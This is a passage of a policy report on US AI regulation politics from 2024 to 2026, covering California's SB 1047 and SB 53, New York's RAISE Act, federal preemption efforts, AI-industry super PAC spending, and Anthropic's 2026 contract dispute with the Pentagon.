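| Remove rules on uniform prices for computing | Accepted |
| Remove checks on cloud customers | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Refused: 72 hours |
| Remove the catch-all category of harm | Refused |

The main shift, from enforcing standards in advance towards punishing harm, closely follows Anthropic's proposal. But Anthropic was not the only influence. Calvin credits discussions with industry, academics and open-source developers, and Andreessen's firm had also attacked the perjury clause.

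On 21 August Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the new version of the bill "likely outweigh its costs", adding that Anthropic was not certain of this. In the letter, Anthropic (2024) estimated that serious misuse of AI might be possible within one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time. It also criticised the bill's supporters for paying too little attention to unnecessary burdens until late in the process. Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory, apart from Musk's, that had come round to the bill, and its endorsement was qualified.

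### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that the bill judged models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. His other main objection was that it ignored how people used a system, so strict rules would cover even a large model's simplest tasks.

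Newsom's point about small models has some force. Biden's order had addressed it with a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. SB 1047 had no such rule, but the legislature could have added one. The complaint about use doesn't address the supporters' argument that someone can steal a general model or turn it to a harmful purpose whatever the developer intended.

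Newsom rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and accepted that California might have to act alone. He turned to a group of experts that included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Casado, whose firm had helped defeat the bill, told a conference that December that he no longer wanted to drive the debate about regulation (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*). His firm's founders soon used campaign money to drive that debate.

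### Washington changes course

The first international summit on AI, held in Britain in November 2023, was called a safety summit, but the third, held in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit. Vice-President JD Vance, who had once worked for Peter Thiel, told the Paris summit that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He said that when large established companies ask for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would serve the public or the companies, repeating the accelerationists' charge of regulatory capture. He also warned other countries against partnering with authoritarian governments to build AI systems. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

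In June the Commerce Department renamed its testing body, the AI Safety Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On 23 July the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which recommended about 90 actions. David Sacks, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, signed its introduction. The White House did not disclose who wrote which clause, but many can be traced to earlier demands.

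The plan called for agencies to remove rules that hold AI back, faster permits for data centres, and official support for open-weight models. Accelerationists had asked for all three, and a16z had backed the last. The plan also told agencies to avoid sending AI money to states with burdensome AI laws, but not to interfere with "prudent" ones. For national-security officials and hawks, it included the measures they had wanted on chip exports, with stronger enforcement, checks on where chips are, and closer control of the parts used to make them. It also included the highly secure data centres they had wanted for military and intelligence work. Its call to export complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies matched Sacks's view that victory means market share.

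Some of the safety camp's programme survived under other names. The renamed centre was to test frontier models for cyber and biological threats, and the plan recommended research into how models reach their answers and how to keep them under control. It also proposed that research institutions with federal funding buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers, which Biden's order had also sought. But the plan placed no obligations on the developers of frontier models, whereas Biden had required them to report.

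### The Senate votes 99 to 1

With no binding federal rules, state laws became the main threat to the accelerationists. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz championed a version that put federal broadband and AI infrastructure money at risk for states that enforced such laws. Sam Altman told Cruz it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Supporters spoke of more than 1,000 state AI laws, a figure that R Street Institute's *AI moratorium removed from 'Big, Beautiful Bill' in 99-1 Senate vote* quotes from its analyst Adam Thierer, but most of these were bills that no state had enacted.

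People with little else in common opposed the moratorium. AI safety advocates called it a gift to companies that wanted to avoid accountability. A majority of Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, defended their states' powers. WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* reports that parents whose children had died after online harm appealed to senators. Conservatives in Congress worried about jobs and deepfakes.

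Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects people against being imitated by AI, negotiated with Cruz to cut the ban to five years and exempt some laws. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* describes how the deal collapsed during the final votes. Blackburn then argued that the wording would let large technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". She joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to delete the ban, and the Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July.

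The margin exaggerates the opposition to the measure. Only Thom Tillis voted against the amendment to delete it, so Cruz must have voted for deletion hours after championing the measure. Republicans held 53 seats and Democrats were united, so a few Republican dissenters were enough to pass the amendment, and the other Republicans had no reason to defend a measure that would be deleted anyway. The dissenters were mainly concerned with children, artists and states' rights, so although the vote protected laws on catastrophic risk, it did not show that senators supported those laws.

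### The December order

Republican leaders tried that autumn to attach preemption to the annual defence bill and failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. A president cannot cancel state laws on his own authority, so the order, published in the Federal Register (2025), relies on indirect pressure:

- The attorney general sets up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
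- The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state laws, and the states concerned lose access to part of a federal broadband fund.
- The Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard that would override state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission explains when a state law that makes a model alter truthful answers amounts to forced deception, which federal law would override.

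The task force's first listed ground for challenging state laws is that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Andreessen's firm had made that argument against SB 1047 sixteen months earlier. The order's description of a "race with adversaries for supremacy" comes from the national-security camp. The order names only one state law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

Trump also ordered his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state laws but leave those on child safety alone. The exemption met one of Blackburn's objections, but it applies only to the proposed law, and nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a state child-safety law. Nearly 300 state lawmakers signed a letter by a South Carolina Republican opposing the strategy, according to The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's most prestigious VC pitches AI regulatory ideas to Congress*.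 The following week, a16z presented its own ideas for a federal law, and Congress took up the question in 2026.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener had meanwhile written a narrower bill, SB 53, based on the advice of Newsom's experts. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, this time without the reservations of the year before, though it still preferred a federal law. Amodei told KQED that the bill required companies to be open about tests Anthropic already ran (*SF's Anthropic backs California AI safety bill after Newsom vetoed 1st attempt*). An analysis for the California Assembly lists two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, as opponents. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto.

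New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June. The legislature's version barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a weaker version, close to SB 53, and signed it in December, days after Trump's order. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, later became a target of the industry's election spending.

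| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as agreed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models that used over 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million | Developers of models that used over 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care; never release a model with an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
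| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 10 percent of the training computation's cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 keeps the size test that Newsom had criticised and covers even fewer companies, so his objection to that test cannot have been decisive. The main change was in the companies' duties. California can punish a company for hiding its safety plan, failing to follow it or lying about it, but not for having a poor one. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. That requirement matters more as companies use such models to help develop the next ones.

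The fines are small for these companies. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The laws therefore depend on publicity, employees and private lawsuits. A published plan that a company ignored would be useful evidence in such a lawsuit.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are also most open to legal challenge over their publication requirements. Trump's order told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that compel developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Both laws mostly require disclosure, and their sponsors left them open to this challenge by giving up SB 1047's rules on conduct to satisfy the industry and two governors.

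## Political money and the quarrel with the White House, 2024 to 2026

In July 2024, while their firm was fighting SB 1047 in California, Ben Horowitz and Marc Andreessen endorsed Donald Trump for president on their podcast, in the episode *Trump Vs. Biden* (2024). Elon Musk had also just endorsed Trump and announced a committee to fund his campaign, according to Axios' *Tech's billionaires warm to Trump* (2024).

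### From investors to officials

Andreessen and Horowitz cited taxes, AI and cryptocurrency as their reasons for endorsing Trump, according to Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024). Andreessen called tax the "final straw". Biden's Treasury wanted to tax the wealthiest people each year on the rising value of assets they had not sold, and venture investors hold most of their wealth in such assets. On AI, they argued that Biden's policies helped established companies at the expense of "little tech", their name for start-ups. They also used the national-security argument. Sherwood News quotes Andreessen as saying that any limits America put on itself would put it at a disadvantage to the rest of the world. Horowitz recalled that Trump had told them over dinner that AI was "very scary" but that China would win if America did not.

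By Andreessen's own account, AI was not the only reason for the alliance, but the alliance gave accelerationists a say in AI policy. Trump appointed David Sacks as his AI and cryptocurrency adviser in December 2024. Sacks was a "special government employee", which let him remain a partner at his investment firm, Craft Ventures, but limited him to 130 days of government work in any 12 months. Craft said he divided his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. In September 2025 the Office of Senator Warren (2025) published a letter pointing out that 167 business days had passed since the inauguration and that the public had no way to check his count.

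Sacks left the post on 26 March 2026, as Reuters' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down* reports. He had presided over the loosening of limits on chip sales to China. He became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, whose members include Andreessen, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, according to the Daily Signal. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen's firm who had helped to shape the AI Action Plan, left the White House at the end of June to start an outside institution on AI policy, according to *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026).

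### The quarrel of October 2025

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, wrote in an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Sacks replied on X on 14 October, accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups.

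Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor Reid Hoffman, one of OpenAI's original backers, took Anthropic's side, according to Nolan (2025), *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

Amodei (2025) replied to Sacks's post a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He listed the company's government work, including a $200 million defence agreement, and its praise for the Action Plan. He wrote that Anthropic had opposed only one provision of Trump's budget bill, the ten-year ban on state AI laws, and would prefer a single federal standard. He said it had supported SB 53 because Congress was too slow. The bill exempted companies with less than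 $500 million in annual revenue, and he said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

Sacks was not persuaded. According to Fortune (2026), he repeated the charge on the *All-In* podcast in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker relayed a second-hand claim that Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point".

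### Testing the charge

The accusation of fear-mongering depends on whether Anthropic believes its own warnings, and the accusation of regulatory capture depends on whom the rules benefit, so the two need different evidence.

The second part draws on the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", which Andreessen had borrowed in 2023 from the economist Bruce Yandle. In the theory, Baptists sincerely campaign for a ban on alcohol and bootleggers profit from it. One company can play both roles. Amodei may truly fear AI and still gain from the rules he asks for, so neither his sincerity nor his profits can settle the question.

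The rules that Anthropic wants would be better evidence. They would support Sacks if they cost smaller rivals more than they cost Anthropic, or if they included permits that keep newcomers out. They would count against him if they exempted small companies but applied to Anthropic.

SB 53 mostly does not support the charge, because its main duties do not apply to start-ups below the revenue threshold. It may still give Anthropic a slight advantage, for two reasons. First, Anthropic already ran the tests the law requires companies to be open about, while a rival that did not would have to start. Second, the cost of compliance does not grow much with a company's size. If it came to $5 million a year, it would be 1 percent of revenue for a company just above the threshold, but less than 0.01 percent for Anthropic at its third-quarter 2026 revenue. An expense of 1 percent would be a nuisance,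 but it would not keep a serious competitor out of a business in which a single training run can cost far more.

Anthropic's conduct over SB 1047 also does not fit the charge of regulatory capture well. A company seeking a barrier to entry should welcome a new regulator, but Anthropic asked California to remove the one proposed in the bill. This is evidence against capture, but not of self-sacrifice, because the request also reduced Anthropic's own burdens.

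Sacks's case became stronger in June 2026, eight months after he first made it. According to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*, Amodei proposed letting governments stop the release of systems that fail safety standards. Outside auditors would have to test models for cyber and biological risks, loss of human control and dangerous automated research. Approval before release delays products and favours companies with experience of the tests. It could also block open-weight models, since an auditor has good reason to fail a model whose safeguards any user can remove. Start-ups use those models instead of paying companies such as Anthropic, which keeps its own weights closed. Amodei's remark about his start-up customers does not answer this point, because Anthropic has much less reason to want start-ups that replace its models than start-ups that build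 on them.

Fortune replied to Sacks in a headline that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but an industry can thrive with very few companies. Amodei bases his proposal on aviation, where two manufacturers build most of the world's large airliners, though largely because designing one costs so much. His proposal might still be right. If AI models can cause a catastrophe, a rule that prevents one may be worth some lost competition, and the capture theory does not help anyone decide whether they can.

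### The same test for the opponents

A company can also capture regulation by weakening it. OpenAI's position in 2023 fit Yandle's theory better than anything Anthropic endorsed in 2025, because Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing system when OpenAI had the most popular chatbot in the world. In August 2024 the company hired Chris Lehane, who had worked on the cryptocurrency industry's election campaign, as its chief global affairs officer. By early 2025, itbb writes in *The Influence Machine*, OpenAI had stopped publicly advocating licensing. That removes the suspicion that it wanted licences to protect its lead, but raises another, since having few binding rules would also suit OpenAI.

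Andreessen's firm has an interest in start-ups because it owns shares in them. But its founders have spent money to override state laws on frontier models that now exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Overriding those laws would mainly help large companies such as OpenAI, in which the firm has also held a stake. The firm's better argument is that a legislature that has regulated large companies can later lower the threshold.

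The same question about self-interest applied to Sacks. He set policy for an industry while he was a partner in a firm that invests in technology, and the council he now co-chairs includes the heads of Nvidia and Meta. These ties do not prove that he acted for his own benefit, any more than Anthropic's revenue proves that Amodei did.

### Two networks of super PACs

In August 2025, Andreessen, Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a super PAC network called Leading the Future to influence Congress (Fortune, 2025). The Republican strategist Zac Moffatt and the Democrat Josh Vlasto run it. Vlasto was also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Leading the Future copied Fairshake's strategy of raising a very large sum, spending heavily against a few critics and supporting allies in both parties.

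Leading the Future works through Think Big, which spends on Democratic races, and American Mission, which spends on Republican ones. The network also includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. In the autumn of 2026 the network added Building the Future, which supports candidates who favour data centres. The network says it wants a single national framework for AI. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, it wants that framework to override stronger state rules.

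Official filings list the main donors. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), shows $25 million from Andreessen's firm in the first quarter of 2026, attributed equally to its two founders. They had given the same amount in August 2025. Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each that September. The network claimed to have raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but its super PACs had declared only $80.8 million by the end of the campaign. Some of the difference may be unpaid pledges or money in the nonprofit.

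Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, set up the opposing network, Public First. Its parent, Public First Action, is also a nonprofit and had raised $80 million by the summer or autumn of 2026. Half came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

Many reporters wrote that Anthropic was paying for campaign advertisements. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* found that Anthropic had barred the nonprofit that received its first $20 million from using the money in federal elections. The company disclosed this only after Transformer asked whether the gift broke the ban on political contributions by government contractors. When Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million in July, it said neither gift could be used to influence any election.

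The restriction matters less than it seems to. If Anthropic pays for public education, other donors' money is free for campaigns. Tax rules also bar such a nonprofit from making campaigning its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that campaigning must stay below half of its spending. Every dollar Anthropic gives for education therefore lets the group spend almost another dollar on elections without breaking the rule.

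By the end of September, Public First's super PACs had raised roughly $30 million, not counting transfers among themselves. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which collects their filings, shows that about $24 million of this came from the parent nonprofit, whose other donors are secret. According to the tracker, Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to one of the committees, and other Anthropic employees gave it about $2.15 million. The network that campaigns for openness about AI thus hides more of its funding than its rival does. But in May 2026, Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) announced a complaint that two super PACs in the accelerationist network, Think Big and American Mission, had used shell companies to conceal what they were buying.

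The size of each campaign depends on what is counted. The FEC figures cover spending for or against named candidates, while the broader totals probably include other advertising and political work.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by its super PACs | $80.8 million | About $30 million by 30 September |
| Spent for or against candidates, from FEC data | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
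| Total midterm spending, as reported after the election | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spent on Alex Bores | $8.2 million against | $15.0 million for |

The first column comes mainly from Citation Needed and the second from Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) and its pages on the related committees. The broader totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Other tallies differ, and *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts Leading the Future's side at $27.9 million.

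Meta set up its own committees to influence elections in the states, where most AI laws were being written. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that the committees were prepared to spend $65 million, and that Meta and Google also created a $10 million group in California. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, counted only $1.9 million of spending by Meta's committees by June, in Texas and Illinois, while the two largest were inactive.

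Musk outspent all of these groups that year, with more than $445 million, and Fairshake spent $166 million. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in all, mainly to Republicans. More than half of their political money therefore went to recipients other than Leading the Future.

### The Bores primary

In November 2025, Leading the Future chose its first target, Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who wrote New York's RAISE Act. He was seeking the Democratic nomination for the Manhattan House seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. The district is so Democratic that the primary would probably decide the election.

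In an early advertisement, the network argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation" (NPR report carried by WYSU, 2026). The two state laws on frontier models differed little, since New York's governor had negotiated a version close to California's. The complaint makes more sense as a warning about what the other 48 states might do. In Texas, where the network was supporting the Republican Chris Gober, its advertisement did not mention AI directly. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes a message about American technology and beating China.

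The attack helped Bores at first. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, wrote that Bores had been far from the front of a crowded field and that becoming the industry's first enemy boosted his campaign. Bores told Weigel the donors "sound terrified". Public First's Democratic committee then spent $15.03 million supporting him, nearly twice what Think Big spent against him. Bores accounted for 57 percent of everything that Public First's super PACs spent for or against candidates that year.

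Bores lost the Democratic House primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, by 35.0 percent to 39.1, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. It was the second most expensive House primary on record, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*.

Think Big spent $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Lasher also had Nadler's support, and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that a super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on Lasher's behalf. Together with Think Big's money, that brings the spending by Bores's opponents to about $18 million, slightly more than Public First's. Little of the AI industry's spending concerned the other candidates, so voters were not choosing between Bores and an industry favourite.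 The margin of four points was small enough that either the advertisements or Nadler's endorsement could have decided the race.

The spending's effect on other politicians may matter more than the seat. Before the vote, Bores warned that it would deter lawmakers from regulating AI, according to Newsday. That effect can't be measured, because nobody can count the bills that lawmakers were too afraid to write. Leading the Future also lost some support because of its win. OpenAI employees objected strongly after the primary, and Brockman withdrew from a second gift of $25 million. In October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would give no more.

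### The November results

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November 2026. By NDTV Profit's count, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, with two races still undecided, as did 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. Those success rates, 85 and 59 percent, are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats, and a donor can reach almost any rate by choosing likely winners.

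The accelerationist network did badly where it took risks in the general election. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports the defeat of the Republican senator Darline Graham, on whom the network had spent between $4 million and $5 million by most counts. Trump had carried South Carolina by 18 points in 2024. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* lists two Republican House candidates, in North Carolina and Montana, who lost after receiving more than $500,000 each. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Carson called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

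These results do not show that AI industry money repels voters. Republicans lost across the country that night, including in Texas, where Musk had spent about $224 million, and Graham might have lost without any help from the industry. The results also provide little evidence of whether the two networks' money worked, because most of it had gone into the primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises The Intercept's analysis of FEC records, which found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections. A proper test would compare backed candidates with similar candidates in similar districts who received nothing.

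In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. By Gage's count, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* cautions that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. People who vote against a data centre may be worried about their electricity bills and have no opinion on superintelligence. The safety camp gained allies in Congress from this anger, but not necessarily more people who share its beliefs.

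The winners' later statements also weaken the idea that the money bought votes in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he later backed state AI regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House, wants "federal guardrails". The network may not need either man's full agreement, because it is easier to block a law than to pass one. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the results that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

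## Anthropic against the Pentagon in 2026

While the AI industry's super PACs prepared for the 2026 primaries, Anthropic was negotiating with the Pentagon over two restrictions on the use of its models. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's models, but the talks continued by email into early March. Anthropic sued in two courts, won in one and lost in the other.

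### Two exceptions

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's model, in 2024. From March 2025 Anthropic's partners supplied them with Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. Judge Rita Lin recounts the history, most of it undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work, and its records contained no concerns about the company as a supplier until the dispute.

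Anthropic let these users do more than its ordinary customers could, including offensive cyber operations. But its terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement. Anthropic could not police these limits, because it could not see what the military typed into Claude or change a model already running on military systems.

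In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its new AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace every restriction with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department, which the administration calls the Department of War, to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

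### Why Amodei wanted limits

Dario Amodei explained his thinking that month in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He still wanted to arm democracies with AI, as he had in *Machines of Loving Grace*, because he feared that autocracies, above all China, would otherwise use it to dominate them. But he opposed any use that would make democracies more like their adversaries. He compared an armed democracy to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.

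Amodei considered mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home entirely illegitimate. He found autonomous weapons harder to judge because a democracy might need them to defend itself, but he feared they would give too few people control over too much force. A ruler turning an army on the public needs thousands of soldiers to obey, and some may refuse, whereas a handful of people could command an army of drones.

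Amodei mainly made a narrower argument to the Pentagon, that today's models make too many mistakes to be trusted with such weapons. Better models would remove that objection but make his fear about obedience more pressing.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would let the department shut it out of sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

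Two days later, Amodei refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that Claude was essential. The Pentagon sent new wording overnight. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) said it came with "legalese" that would let the military ignore the safeguards at will.

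At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency on Truth Social to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He accused Anthropic of hiding behind the rhetoric of "effective altruism", and officials returned to that theme in September. The following Monday, Hegseth's staff wrote the memorandum justifying the designation, and he signed the formal decision on 3 March.

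### The argument over who decides

The government's case begins with democratic authority. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws and courts enforce them, but nobody elected Amodei. Palmer Luckey, the co-founder of Anduril, made this argument on X, asking whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. He added that even a ban on targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. A supplier that writes the ban can also claim the right to interpret it.

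The government also had a practical argument, that a commander under attack cannot wait for a company's permission. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call them for an exception. The government further argued that Anthropic could train its preferences into a model, and that soldiers might discover a refusal only during a battle. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) defended the designation in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a vital supplier reserving control over lawful military uses.

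The Pentagon said it did not want to do either of the things Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said on X that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the military did not want weapons operating without human involvement, according to DW. He called permission for all lawful purposes "a simple, common-sense request", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. If the Pentagon did not want to do either, Anthropic's exceptions would not have prevented anything the military wanted to do. The Pentagon could reply that the precedent mattered more, because a military with dozens of suppliers cannot follow a different set of private rules for each.

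Amodei responded that allowing any "lawful" surveillance would permit too much. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. One record reveals little, and no agency has enough analysts to combine them all. That limit has protected people more than the law has, but AI removes it by assembling the records into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale".

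On weapons, Amodei argued that a supplier should not sell a product for a use in which it expects the product to fail. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but it had not accepted. He also denied wanting a say in particular operations. The only example Michael cited was an unnamed Anthropic executive who had asked another supplier about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use.

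Neither side disputed that the Pentagon could buy its AI elsewhere, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. Even at their strongest, the government's arguments are reasons to end a contract. They don't justify Hegseth's order, which required even a company that sells boots to the army to stop using Claude to write its invoices.

### What OpenAI signed that night

Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. OpenAI named the same two limits as Anthropic and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a risk. The contracts differ in how they protect those limits.

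| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful uses except two | "All lawful purposes", consistent with law and safety protocols |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | At first, no "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; from 2 March, no intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
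| Who runs the model | The government and its contractors | OpenAI, in the cloud, with its own filters and security-cleared staff |
| Intelligence agencies | May use Claude | The NSA and similar Pentagon agencies need a separate agreement |

OpenAI's clause on weapons forbids only what other rules already forbid, and the Pentagon writes some of those rules. OpenAI says the contract fixes those rules as they stood when it signed, but in the wording it published, only the directive on testing has a date. OpenAI relies more on running its models in the cloud, because it thinks a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This gives some protection, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for drones that stay connected to it.

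The surveillance clause is stronger. The March version covers the purchased records that Amodei had warned about, and on paper it comes close to what Anthropic wanted. But because of the words "intentionally" and "deliberate," it may not cover Americans' data that the military collects while looking for something else.

The Pentagon let OpenAI keep far more practical control than Anthropic ever had. Anthropic could not alter a model after handing it over, whereas OpenAI runs the model itself and can update its filters at any time. Fear that a supplier would interfere during an operation therefore cannot explain why officials welcomed one company and punished the other. A better explanation is that OpenAI let the law define the limits, at least in the general clause, while Anthropic insisted on defining two of them itself. Mowshowitz, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, called the "all lawful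 use" language highly unusual.

In a memo to his staff that leaked the following week, Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater" and said Anthropic was out of favour partly for not supporting Trump. He later apologised for the memo's tone. Anthropic and the Pentagon were still trading drafts, however. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

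### How technologists took sides

Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter backing Anthropic's two limits. It warned that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. In March some of them, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, wrote on X that "Anthropic hates Western Civilization". His Grok models were among those that replaced Claude. David Sacks, still the White House's AI adviser at the time, had accused Anthropic the previous October of trying to bring in "woke AI" through Democratic states' laws, and Trump's post called Anthropic a "woke company". Alex Karp of Palantir, whose military software had relied on Claude, warned that AI companies that threatened white-collar jobs and refused the military were inviting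 nationalisation. Luckey and Karp sell to the Pentagon, but both had held these views for years.

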